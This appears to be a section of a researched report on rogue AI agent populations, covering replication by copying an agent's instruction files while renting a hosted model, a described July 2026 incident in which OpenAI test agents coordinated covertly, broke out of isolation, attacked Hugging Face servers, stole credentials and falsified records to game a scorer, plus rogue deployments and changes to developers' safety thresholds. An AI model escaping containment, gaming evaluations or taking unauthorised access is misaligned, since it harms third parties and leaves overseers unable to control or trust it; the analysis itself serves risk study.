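The two positions are compatible. A population that is very hard to eliminate may still do only moderate harm, as long-lived botnets show. An agent that could run a profitable business while police looked for it could probably also help a criminal who had its weights, or speed up AI research for its developer. Those dangers could arrive at the same time or earlier and involve far more computing power than fugitive agents could rent. The case for giving such populations low priority was stronger when agents could not complete the individual steps, and it would weaken if they could complete all of them reliably.

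### Copying the instructions and renting the model

An agent can also spread without copying its model's weights. OpenClaw, an open-source agent program that became popular in early 2026, stores what distinguishes one agent from another, such as its instructions and personality, in a few text files totaling about 50 kilobytes. To make a working copy of itself, an agent has to put these files on another server, install the free program there, and connect it to a company's language model. The UK AI Security Institute had already included this kind of copying in RepliBench, its set of replication tests.

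These files upload in 0.04 seconds at 10 megabits a second, while a large model's weights can take days. The model runs elsewhere, so the new server can be cheap and doesn't need powerful chips. This raises K, the ceiling on the population.

The tradeoff is that every copy depends on a company to supply the model, and that company could refuse to provide it if it identified the agents. The model is like what designers of self-replicating factories call a vitamin part, one that the factory needs but cannot make itself.

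If one company refused to serve the agents, however, they could switch to another company's model or to an open-weight one. Hosting companies could also shut down the agents' servers, and payment companies could close their accounts. Experience with criminal software suggests that such efforts would have to continue. In 2021 authorities in eight countries seized the servers of Emotet, a large malware network, and made arrests, but within a year it was spreading again.

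The likely harms are scams, spam and stolen computing power, much like those of computer viruses. A population that carried its own highly capable model would be more dangerous, because no supplier could cut it off. But a population that copied only its agents' files and relied on a supplier's model would probably appear first, because that takes much less skill. Selection would also have more variation to act on in such a population, since agents can easily edit their own instructions.

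### The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents from OpenAI broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was testing how well two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it never meant to release, could exploit weaknesses in software. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability, and had tried to isolate them from the internet. OpenAI accepts in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the agents' actions were misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

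METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the best count. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. About 1,200 found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of those agents joined the attack. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers, obtained passwords and keys, and downloaded four private collections of code.

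The trouble began with 198 of the test's 898 tasks, which no model had ever solved and which may have been impossible. They made up 22 percent of the test but 93 percent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. Many agents kept working and looked for a way to get a passing score without doing the task.

OpenAI says this led to Hugging Face because the agents were trying to steal solutions, while METR thinks most of them wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Neither explanation involves the agents trying to survive or multiply.

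### A population without replication

More than 50 agents joined the group within a few hours of the first one, but they did not copy themselves. OpenAI's test system had launched them, and they joined when they came across the messages. The group could not grow larger than the number of agents OpenAI was running, and activity fell after many of the runs ended on 12 July.

The agents divided up work. METR estimates that a single agent sent about a tenth of all assignments during its active periods. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received work traceable to that agent. Some agents risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results might help the others. Together, the agents reached milestones that METR says none could have reached alone.

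The argument from 2023 was about thousands or millions of copies, but only about 700 agents were needed to break into a large technology company. A rogue population therefore might not have to be enormous to do damage. However, these agents used OpenAI's computers and did not have to earn money, pay rent or replace lost copies, so the incident provides almost no evidence about whether a rogue population could support itself.

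OpenAI missed several chances to stop it. A security alert on 27 June led staff to the tests, but those on call advised that halting them was unnecessary. On 5 July the company took a shared service offline after finding that agents had taken it over. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and the next day agents reached the internet and set up a new channel. OpenAI received another alert on 19 July and began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later. A replicator that doubled every three days would have multiplied about thirteen-fold in the 11 days from when the agents reached the internet to when OpenAI began stopping the tests.

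Hugging Face had detected the intrusion by itself. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the company used AI to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days. Safeguards on commercial models had blocked the work because they could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker, so the company ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines. Safeguards that make attacks harder can therefore also slow the defence, and Hugging Face advises others to have a suitable model ready before they need it.

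### Whether any copy got away

The researcher Oliver Sourbut distinguishes breaking in, breaking out and full escape. In the plain sense of those words, the agents broke out when they got past the limits of OpenAI's test environment, and they broke in when they entered Hugging Face's systems. A full escape would have required a working copy to keep running on computers that OpenAI did not control.

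OpenAI's account of the intrusion describes no such copy. The agents left scripts on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. They stored data and stolen credentials in an account at another company, and used a third party's machine as a relay. None of this could plan anything without the models, which ran on OpenAI's computers. On their own, the scripts were in much the same position as machines infected with the Conficker worm after defenders had cut them off from the worm's makers.

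Hugging Face then removed the attackers' access, rebuilt the affected machines and replaced the credentials. OpenAI ended the tests and by 23 July had reported shutting down all work involving the research model's family and locking away the weights. On 29 July it found and shut down another version from the same family. That version was running on OpenAI's own systems, so it had not escaped, but the discovery shows that an owner can overlook a running model.

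On this evidence, the incident was a serious but contained failure. Although it harmed other companies, the attack could not continue without agents that OpenAI could switch off.

The evidence comes largely from OpenAI, however. METR and its partner Redwood Research sent three people to the company for six days. They concentrated on the period from 7 to 13 July and did not check the claims in OpenAI's own report. They found small falsified entries in about 7 percent of the agents' records they evaluated. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors see. The agents were trying to mislead the scorer, and nothing suggests they were hiding a copy. Still, a separate search for copies outside OpenAI would be stronger evidence than an account with no mention of any.

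On 19 July, agents using a different OpenAI model found material that earlier agents had left in shared storage and used it to regain administrator access. OpenAI had also trained the research model during a period when agents could already exchange messages through shared storage, and training sometimes rewarded agents for successfully using unauthorised channels. Switching off one group of agents therefore did not remove what they had learned, and OpenAI also had to clear out the files and change the training.

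### Rogue deployments inside AI companies

A model can get out of control without leaving its developer. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments* introduced the term "rogue deployment" for a model running without the safety measures that its developer relies on. The AI itself, an employee, or an outside hacker might start one.

If a rogue deployment runs on the developer's own computers, most of the difficulties in METR's 2024 scenario disappear, because the weights are already there and the developer pays for the chips and electricity. But the developer also has a large advantage in stopping it, since it owns the building and can cut the power, so the danger is greatest while nobody knows that the deployment exists.

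In 2026 METR reported on whether AI systems could already start small deployments outside human control. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* explains that a model might do so because developers reward models for solving problems aggressively, or at least for convincing people that they have solved them. METR found that agents "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. An agent might therefore take extra computing power to finish an assignment, without any lasting aim of escaping.

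A small deployment is far from a population that could survive a determined search by the company. But the July incident showed that agents can obtain some of the access they would need. OpenAI had to delete 22 administrator accounts and shut down six computing environments that agents had created on its systems.

### Red lines on self-replication

In March 2024 a group of Chinese and Western scientists, including Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, met in Beijing and agreed on several red lines for AI. One was that no system should be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which researchers and public figures launched in September 2025, asked governments to reach an agreement by the end of 2026 and gave self-replication as an example of what they might prohibit.

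It is hard to say whether anyone has crossed the Beijing line. Researchers at Fudan University claimed in the title of their first paper that AI systems had surpassed it. They were right on a literal reading, since the statement prohibits the ability to self-replicate and not just its use. But on that reading, publishing almost any capable open-weight model would be a violation. The models had also copied themselves only to a machine that the researchers provided. A line drawn at sustained survival outside human control would match the danger better, but it would be much harder to test, and a test that waited for proof of survival would come too late.

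### Thresholds that developers changed

AI companies wrote similar limits into their safety frameworks, which set out what a company will do when its models reach certain abilities. Three of the largest developers later removed or weakened those limits.

Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, treated early signs of autonomous replication as a reason to apply its third level of safeguards. In October 2024, Anthropic replaced this threshold with a "checkpoint". If a model reached the checkpoint, Anthropic would test it more and prepare safeguards faster, but would not automatically have to apply them. The new policy had a separate threshold for models that could automate AI research.

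OpenAI's December 2023 framework included survival and replication "in the wild" in its highest risk level for autonomy. The April 2025 version moved autonomous replication to a list of research categories, which OpenAI said could cause severe harm but did not yet meet its criteria for closer tracking. Those criteria include a plausible route to harm and a way to measure the risk.

Google DeepMind's May 2024 framework included a threshold for a model that could acquire resources and use them to run additional copies of itself on rented hardware. The February 2025 version removed that threshold but kept others for cyberattacks and AI research.

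The July incident gives these decisions some support. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did not earn money or install their weights elsewhere, so they might not have triggered a threshold for replication. Thresholds for hacking ability were more relevant. The incident also shows that a company with such thresholds can still fail to contain its models while testing them for that ability.

OpenAI's reason for the change has become weaker since 2025, because several groups have measured self-replication in some form. These measurements are imperfect, but no worse than many of the tests companies use for other dangers. Measurement matters most before a developer publishes a model's weights, because the developer cannot withdraw copies that people have downloaded.
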